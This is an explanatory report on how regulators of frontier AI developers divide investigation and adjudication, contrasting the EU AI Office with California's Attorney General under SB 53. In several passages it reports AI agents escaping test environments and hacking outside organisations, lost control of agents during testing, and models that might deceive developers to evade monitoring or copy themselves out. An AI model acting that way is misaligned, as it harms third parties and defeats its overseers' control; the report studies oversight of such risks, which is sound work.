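# Who investigates and who decides: enforcement structures for regulators of frontier AI developers

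## The basic structures: one body or two

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws that bind such companies identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both. The *enforcement structure* is the way the legislature divides the work of enforcing those laws among public bodies. One option is an *integrated agency*, which investigates a suspected breach, decides whether it happened and sets the sanction, subject to later review by a court. Another is the *prosecutorial model*, in which the enforcer investigates and brings the case, and a separate court or tribunal decides it.

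Suppose a developer publishes a list of the safety tests it will run before releasing a model. It then releases a model, and a regulator suspects that the developer skipped some of them. Who gathers the evidence, who decides whether the developer broke the rule, and who can stop the release?

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with "high" cybersecurity risk, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model the company put in that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's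 wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the safeguards as applying only to models with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over extended periods), and said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company also said that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

The company and its critics disagree about what a document means and about what a model can do, and an enforcement structure determines who decides both questions.

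### Four functions

Enforcement involves four jobs. *Investigating* means gathering evidence, such as test logs, internal messages and perhaps access to the model itself. *Charging* means making a formal accusation that names a rule and the alleged breach. *Deciding* means making a binding ruling on whether the company broke the rule. *Sanctioning* means setting the consequence, which may be a fine, an order to change a practice or an order to stop. Lawyers call deciding and sanctioning together *adjudication*.

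The decision to charge is easy to overlook. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI publicly, but enforcing SB 53 is up to the California Attorney General, whose office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. If an enforcer declines to charge, no judge rules on what the framework meant.

In an integrated agency, the same body would investigate the missing tests and decide the case. A case team demands the test records from the developer. If the records look thin, the agency sends the developer a written statement of the suspected breach, and the developer sees the evidence and replies. Senior officials or a board of commissioners then either close the case or find a breach and set the fine. The developer can ask a court to annul that decision. The European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, can both investigate a developer and fine it up to 3% of annual sales,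 according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report that relays Bloomberg.

A prosecutorial regulator also starts with a compulsory demand for documents, but to bring a charge it files a complaint in court, where it is one of two parties. The developer can demand documents of its own, cross-examine the regulator's experts and bring rival ones. A judge, or in some cases a jury, decides whether the breach happened. The regulator can propose a penalty, but the court sets it. SB 53 follows this model, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. California's Attorney General took the same route when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 under an older law on unfair business practices, a case described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the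 public* (2026).

Both paths involve courts, but they differ in which side has to go to one. An integrated agency's decision generally stands unless the developer persuades a court to overturn it, whereas a prosecutorial regulator has to persuade a court before its accusation has any effect. Delay and doubt therefore tend to favour the agency in an integrated structure and the developer in a prosecutorial one.

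The same difference determines who can stop the release. An *emergency order* temporarily stops or limits conduct before anyone has decided the case. An integrated agency can issue one itself if its statute allows, but a prosecutorial regulator has to ask a judge. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's Attorney General did this when he filed for a temporary injunction that would, among other requirements, stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight.

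Drug law avoids the problem because a company cannot market a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the regulator can stop a release by doing nothing. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributes much of the FDA's power to this control over market entry and finds the equivalent controls for AI haphazard. Where a law does not require prior approval, the regulator must rely on the power to issue or obtain an emergency order to stop a release.

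### Three types from competition law

The longest record for comparing these choices comes from competition law, which deals with cartels, mergers and the abuse of market power. Its enforcers also face large companies with good lawyers, and must work through complicated evidence. The Canadian scholars Michael Trebilcock and Edward Iacobucci sort competition regimes into three types.

In the *bifurcated judicial model*, the enforcer takes its cases to the ordinary courts. The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, for example, sues in federal court, before judges who may also hear patent, drug or immigration cases.

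In the *bifurcated agency model*, the enforcer argues before a specialist tribunal. Canada is the usual example. Goldman and Joneja, in *The Institutional Design of Canadian Competition Law*, describe its separate statutory bodies for enforcement and adjudication. The Competition Bureau investigates and brings cases, and the Competition Tribunal, on which judges sit with lay members, decides them.

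In the *integrated agency model*, one body both investigates and decides. Germany's federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has divisions that investigate and decide cases, and companies can appeal their decisions to the higher regional court in Düsseldorf.

Canada's arrangement matters for AI because a specialist tribunal can, in principle, be both expert and separate from the investigators. However, this requires a second institution, which needs a steady supply of cases to stay expert.

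Countries also mix the types. The United States, for example, has an integrated competition agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), alongside the Justice Department. A *self-regulatory organisation* is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. It falls outside the classification because it is private. Lawfare reports that officials in the US executive branch are actively considering one for AI. It explains that such a body enforces its rules directly, and that a member can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. All four functions start inside one organisation, as in an integrated agency, but the supervising agency and the court can correct its decisions.

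Who decides is only one of the choices a legislature faces. Kovacic and Hyman (2012), in *Competition Agency Design*, describe nine that a government must make when it designs a system for implementing competition law, discuss the trade-offs in each and examine how they depend on one another. The OECD's *The Optimal Design, Organisation and Powers of Competition Authorities* (2023) mentions several such choices: where the authority sits within government, how independent it is, whether it has one mandate or several, and whether it follows a prosecutorial or an administrative model. The OECD considers no single design optimal, and says that what works in one country may not work as well in another.

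An integrated agency and a prosecutorial regulator usually differ in budget, staff, legal tradition and political backing as well as in the allocation of functions, so a difference in their results does not show that the allocation caused it.

The content of the rules also complicates the choice of model. Nazzini, in *Models of competition law enforcement*, asks whether that choice depends only on efficiency and principle, or whether the rules shape the model and the model in turn shapes the rules. A generalist judge can apply an AI rule such as "run the tests you said you would run" to most facts, but "keep the risk acceptable" leaves nearly everything to whoever decides. The vaguer the duty, the more the adjudicator makes policy, and the more it matters which body adjudicates. The Codex dispute suggests that even the first kind of rule can become vague when the company writes the text that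 the regulator has to enforce.

### Integrated does not mean inquisitorial

A second distinction concerns procedure. In an *inquisitorial procedure*, the decision-maker directs the search for evidence. In an *adversarial procedure*, opposing parties present evidence to a decision-maker who does not investigate. People confuse this distinction with the number of bodies because integrated agencies are often inquisitorial and prosecutorial regulators often appear before adversarial courts.

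An enforcement system can have adversarial hearings without separate bodies to prosecute and decide, or separate bodies without adversarial hearings. The FTC is an example of the first. When it brings a case in its own forum, the commissioners vote to issue a complaint, and agency lawyers prosecute it before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer whom the agency employs. The company's lawyers call witnesses and cross-examine the agency's. Either side can then appeal to the commissioners who voted for the complaint, so one body charges, decides and sanctions.

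A German criminal trial has the reverse combination. The prosecutor brings the charge and a separate institution, the court, decides it. But the judges question the witnesses themselves, and the law requires them to look for relevant evidence that neither side has offered.

Changing who decides addresses the concern that officials who have built a case will believe it, while changing the procedure addresses the concern that a decision-maker will see only the evidence one side chose to show. A legislature can make these choices separately. It can let either a separate tribunal or an integrated agency question a developer's engineers on its own initiative, and it can provide for cross-examination within an agency.

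### Four yardsticks

*Speed* is the time from the first suspicion to a binding result. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. That was a prompt start, but a request for information does not decide a case, so the time to a binding result is still being counted.

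*Expertise* is the ability to judge technical evidence, for example to decide whether OpenAI's proxy tests were good enough to show that a model lacked long-range autonomy. An enforcer can hire excellent engineers and still lose a case if the court cannot understand their evidence, so the expertise of the body that decides matters at least as much as that of the investigators.

A decision-maker should be *independent* of the investigators' case, of politicians and of the industry. Someone who has built a case tends to judge it proved (*prosecutorial bias*), and regulators can drift towards serving the companies they oversee (*capture*). A structure may protect one kind of independence but not another. For example, an elected attorney general cannot rule on his own lawsuit, but having to win elections exposes him to political pressure.

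*Reputation* covers both the agency's standing, which affects whether companies heed a warning before any case begins, and the effect of the agency's acts on a company's standing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for a supervisory authority with its own enforcement powers, relied partly on the second effect by suggesting that the authority could "name and shame" developers that did not comply. Publicity affects a company's standing even before anyone has decided whether it broke the rules. When California's Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September 2026, Tom's Hardware explained that a subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation.

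These criteria conflict. A separate court protects the developer from the investigators' bias, but the second hearing takes time. Close daily contact with a company builds expertise, but also the familiarity that leads to capture.

### What is particular about frontier AI

A frontier AI regulator would police only a few companies, whereas competition authorities police whole economies. The LessWrong essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six US companies at the frontier, and ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* confines its proposed federal regime to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". With so few companies, an agency can assign a team to each, as the US Federal Reserve did in 2014 with 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. For courts, the small number is a disadvantage, because so few developers will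 probably produce few lawsuits, and a judge who sees one AI case in a career has little chance to learn from it.

Frontier AI developers are also rich. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is about 1/180,000 of that half. The AI Now Institute says more generally that penalties can be "little more than a budget line" for firms this large. Orders that change what a company may do are likely to matter more than fines, so it probably also matters which body can issue them.

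The companies hold nearly all the evidence. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible, said in November 2026 that developers had reported incidents to the Commission but that it still lacked an overall picture. The article also reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their AI agents were doing. Any structure therefore needs compulsory powers to obtain information. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for going further and adopting supervision, in which regulatory staff have both information-gathering powers and wide discretion, and can ask questions without first suspecting a breach. Supervision fits most easily into an integrated agency, because the people who know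 the company can act on what they learn. A prosecutorial regulator could supervise too, but it would have to turn that knowledge into evidence a court accepts.

Models change faster than most legal cases move. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. By July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, which broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ruling on the February release that took even a year would concern a model OpenAI had already superseded. The ruling could still settle what the developer's framework meant, and so bind the next release, but it would come too late to protect anyone from GPT-5.3-Codex.

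Some of the harm may be impossible to undo. *Dedicated continuous supervision* predicts that the most serious future risks will arise during development, when a company uses its most advanced models internally. Such a model might undermine the safety training of its successors, copy itself out of the company's control or be stolen. Nobody can yet say how likely these events are, but the Hugging Face attack did happen during testing. An order that only blocked a release would not have prevented it, so the power to stop a developer has to cover work done before release.

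## An integrated agency at work: the European Commission's AI Office

The European Union chose an integrated agency to enforce the rules for frontier models in its 2024 AI Act. The Act places duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying *systemic risk*. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and cyberattack.

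These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

In the Commission's online consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers model evaluations, *Article 93* covers corrective measures, and *Article 101* covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedural details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

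### Who prepares a case and who decides it

The legal definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* makes the AI Office a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The law firm Orrick (2024) explains that the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models and delegates it to the Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists fines among the Office's own powers, but this is shorthand for the Commission's powers.

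The Act assigns the AI Office, by name, to hold dialogues with developers and evaluate models. It gives the Commission the power to request information, demand access to a model, request corrective measures, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. Officials in the Office therefore prepare a case, and the Commission, a college of 27 commissioners, decides whether to impose a fine.

Little else separates the investigators from the decision-makers. Neither the four articles nor the procedural regulation bars the officials who investigated from drafting the decision. The regulation gives the developer a right to reply in writing, but not to an oral hearing. It also has no equivalent of the hearing officer, an official outside the case team who protects the parties' procedural rights in EU competition cases. The commissioners do not build the case themselves, which is some protection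 against prosecutorial bias, but they depend on a file and a draft that the investigators wrote. Commissioner Virkkunen also comments publicly on the companies under scrutiny and belongs to the college that would fine them.

### Requests for information

Most contact between the Office and developers is informal. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission Q&A page, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

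In the earlier example of a developer suspected of skipping its announced safety tests, the tip might come from an incident report, a whistleblower, or a *downstream provider* (a company that builds the model into its own product and has a legal right to complain). Under Article 91, the Commission can then demand the documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request this information.

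Under Article 91, the Commission can request information from a developer whenever it needs it to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. This comes close to the supervision that Peter Wills advocates. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

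Article 101 sets a single ceiling on fines, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act's duties, refused or misleading information, refused access and ignored measures. In every case the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article for Lawfare, instead gives a ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for developers that withhold information or deny access to a model. Those figures probably come from Article 99(5), which, according to the legal news site Mondaq, covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

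The difference affects a developer's incentives. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual sales has test logs that would prove a serious breach. If the ceiling for withholding evidence were 1%, the company could be fined up to €200 million for hiding the logs, but up to €600 million for the breach if it handed them over. With a single ceiling, withholding evidence can cost as much as the breach itself. The company might still hide the logs in the hope that nobody learns they exist.

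It is less clear when the Commission can fine a developer for not answering a request for information. Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, and the Commission can fine it for not answering only after formally deciding to require an answer. Mondaq describes the same distinction for some AI systems under the AI Act. Article 91 does not contain this distinction and provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested". But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a new one, and that a company would risk a fine for not answering the second. If the Commission does this, a developer can delay its answer by at least one round of correspondence.

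### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly when the developer's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent.

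To carry out the evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model. Under the procedural regulation, this access covers the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) and the computers that host it. Evaluators can ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and to receive every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, and the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the work.

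The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the testing. Otherwise, the developer could see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and fix only those.

Outside experts can do the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The Commission selects them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider:

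- shared ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider;
- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

These are factors to weigh, and none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as thin, so a strict ban could leave very few candidates. Experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment. The developer can object to an expert, giving reasons, but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment based solely on an objection if the developer "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria, but not otherwise.

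Before demanding access, the AI Office can open a *structured dialogue*, in which it asks about the developer's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The Act also allows one before the Office requests information or measures. The dialogue is always optional, and only the Office can start it. The developer in the example could use it to explain why the tests are missing before anyone else examines the model.

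### Corrective measures and emergency orders

Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of measure where it considers them necessary and appropriate. It can ask the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to take steps to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

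The request to comply does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the developer in the example skipped its tests, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55 without evaluating the model. But it would apparently need to complete an evaluation before it could request specific safety measures. The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such precondition, so formally the Commission can take the most drastic measure in fewer steps than a moderate one. It would still have to justify the measure as necessary, which would be difficult without technical evidence.

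Withdrawal also has practical limits. A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut off European customers within hours, but once it has published the weights, people keep their copies whatever the Commission orders. Withdrawal also does not cover internal use, so in a case like the Hugging Face attack the Commission would have to request that the company reduce the risk, for example by isolating the test environment better.

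The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

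A developer might challenge the legal basis of such an order. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission created this power in a regulation that was supposed to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets conditions for doing so quickly. No court has ruled on this.

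### Closing a case with commitments

A case can also end by agreement through *commitments*, which are promises by a company that an agency makes binding instead of finding a breach. During the structured dialogue that precedes a request for measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies use commitments to end an investigation without a formal finding against them.

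In the example, the developer might promise to run the missing tests, give outside evaluators access before each release and report the results to the Office. The public would get better testing sooner than through a contested case, and the developer would avoid a finding that might damage its reputation. But the Commission would not have to decide whether skipping the tests broke Article 55, so other developers would learn little about what the law requires.

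In competition law, the Commission can fine a company simply for breaching a binding commitment. Article 101 of the AI Act does not clearly provide for this, because its list covers failure to comply with a measure the Commission *requested*, and a commitment is something the developer offered. The procedural regulation instead lets the Commission reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision to close relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission would then still have to prove the original breach. A well-drafted decision would therefore contain commitments that an outsider can check, such as running a named test by a certain date.

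### The fine and the courts

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer a formal accusation, called *preliminary findings*. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The draft rules guaranteed only 14 days, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer asks before it expires and gives good reasons. It can disregard anything that arrives late.

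The developer can see the evidence only after it receives the preliminary findings, and it then gets the documents they mention, with business secrets blacked out. A limited group of the developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full file, but they must not show the developer the confidential parts, which may include a rival's test results. Even this group cannot see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove a breach.

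The Commission then closes the case or adopts a decision. It sets any fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and considers commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

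The Commission has plenty of time to impose a fine. The limitation period is five years from the conduct, or from the end of the conduct if it continues. The five years restart whenever the Commission requests information or access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce payment, and that period can also restart or pause.

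A developer can challenge the fine in the EU courts. Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction over it, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. The courts normally review other decisions, such as a demand for access to a model, only for legality, so they can annul a decision but not replace it. A challenge does not suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so a developer that wants to withhold its weights while the case is pending has to win an interim ruling first.

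### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission began with requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August 2026. That fits an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, in which Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, three days after the interview was published.

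According to Euractiv, the Commission's questions on safety and security covered, among other things, how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but named no companies. She said others had not, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Informal cooperation can thus spare a developer a formal request, at least for a while.

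The other set went to more than 30 companies and dealt with copyright. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the replies were about safety and security. The two accounts may describe overlapping questionnaires, since Mätzler says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55.

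The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and hacked outside organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the Commission asked both companies for details in October, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

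Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies before the end of 2026 or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a binding commitment or a fine. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

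If proceedings open, the outcome will probably depend on whether the Act covers what a developer does before release. The Act contains exemptions for research, and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission will be the first to decide which reading is correct.

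### Where a case can stall

Articles 91 to 93 do not allow the Commission to enter a company's offices or seize files, so it depends on what developers hand over. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but that power applies to certain AI systems, such as products that a company builds on its own model. The Commission could perhaps use it to investigate a chatbot and come across evidence about its underlying model. That would help less with an unreleased model that no product uses yet.

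Incomplete answers are hard to punish because the Commission has to show that something is missing, and the developer knows far better than the Office what its logs contain. In November, about four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission still lacked an overall picture of the incidents. A fine for withholding information also requires the same procedure as a fine for unsafe conduct, with preliminary findings, access to the file and at least 21 days to reply. A daily penalty for delay would put more pressure on the developer. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in explaining how to set an amount, but the sentence that grants the power mentions only fines.

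A developer has more grounds to object when the Commission seeks access to a model. It can claim that the evaluators do not need the weights to answer their question, that the Commission's systems are not secure enough to hold them, or that an expert has worked for a competitor. Some of these objections will be sincere, since stolen weights could do great harm. The Commission can reduce the risk of theft by testing the model on the developer's own computers, but then it has to trust an environment that the developer controls.

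Dialogue can take even longer, because the Act sets no time limit for it. The Commission loses little by waiting, since each invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the limitation period. The developer can keep selling its model in the meantime, and it can offer commitments only in a dialogue. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and the Office may also find talks less work than an evaluation. It could set itself a deadline and begin an evaluation if the developer has offered nothing verifiable by then. An interim order could protect the public while the talks continue, but it requires prima facie evidence of a breach, and the Office may have opened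 the dialogue to find that evidence.

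## A prosecutorial regulator at work: attorneys general and the courts

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty against a developer only by suing it. To see how that would work, suppose Attorney General Rob Bonta took up the Midas Project's disputed claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required.

### How a case reaches the Attorney General

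SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not the Attorney General, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Office must review incident reports and may share them with other state agencies, but it does not have to send them to the Attorney General.

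The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a *catastrophic risk*, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", a deputy director of the Office told a state hearing in August 2026, according to Mission Local. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers that gap a mistake. OpenAI itself has since asked California to widen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another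 company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A missing safeguard that has injured nobody would not trigger a report either, so the Codex case would more likely start with an outside complaint or an employee's tip. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against a *covered employee* who tells the Attorney General about a suspected violation. If the employee shows that the tip contributed to retaliation such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But the term covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who noticed the missing safeguards would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,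 2025) traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments.

### The demand for documents

SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to inspect a developer or test its models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

The Attorney General therefore relies on the *investigative subpoena*, a compulsory demand for documents or testimony that California's state departments can issue before they sue anyone. If a company refuses to answer, he has to ask a court to order it to comply, even if he has not yet accused anyone of wrongdoing. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order.

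California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

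In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave the state "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also says that OpenAI admitted in the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports it has published and says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

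An attorney general can also send a company a cease and desist letter. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta demanded that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, immediately stop the creation of sexual images of people without their consent (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but it warns the company that a lawsuit may follow.

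### From complaint to appeal

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts, the law and the remedy the state wants. SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations must report incidents and publish some information about their models, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

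SB 53 provides for penalties but not for an *injunction*, a court order to do or stop doing something. To get one, Bonta could add a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

On 16 November 2026, about seven weeks after the subpoena, he used that older law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit makes one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants an injunction, the return of any money and profits OpenAI gained unlawfully, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

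The total penalty depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. If each of the 80 reported losses of control were one violation, the two OpenAI entities that the state has named would owe $400,000 between them. But a judge can also count each misleading statement as a violation, as happened when California won a case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a penalty of $302 million in that case, at $1,250 per violation.

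Once the suit is under way, both sides exchange evidence in a process called *discovery*. The state can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and OpenAI can do the same with the state's experts. The state could also ask to inspect the model. If OpenAI objected, the judge would weigh the need for access against the cost and the security risk, and could restrict who sees the results.

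At trial, the state has the burden of proof. SB 53 does not set a special standard, so the state has to meet California's usual standard for civil cases, the *preponderance of the evidence*, by showing that its claim is more likely true than not. In the Codex case, it would have to prove that OpenAI's framework required the extra safeguards and that OpenAI did not apply them. If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, the state would also have to prove that the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

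Each side would call experts to argue about what OpenAI's proxy tests showed. If the judge found the experts' evidence evenly balanced, OpenAI would win. OpenAI would therefore benefit from the lack of a definitive test for autonomy, which its own framework depends on.

The state might instead accuse OpenAI of making a false statement about its compliance. SB 53 excuses such a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Under California's general rules of evidence, a party normally has to prove its own defence, so OpenAI would probably have to prove both.

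A judge would probably decide the case without a jury. In 2020, the California Supreme Court held that companies have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, although no court has yet decided the question for SB 53. The judge would set the penalty based on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so five skipped tests on one model might be one violation or five.

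The losing side can appeal. The appeals court decides questions of law afresh, including what SB 53 means, but it accepts the trial judge's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. So the trial judge's view of the technical evidence is likely to be final.

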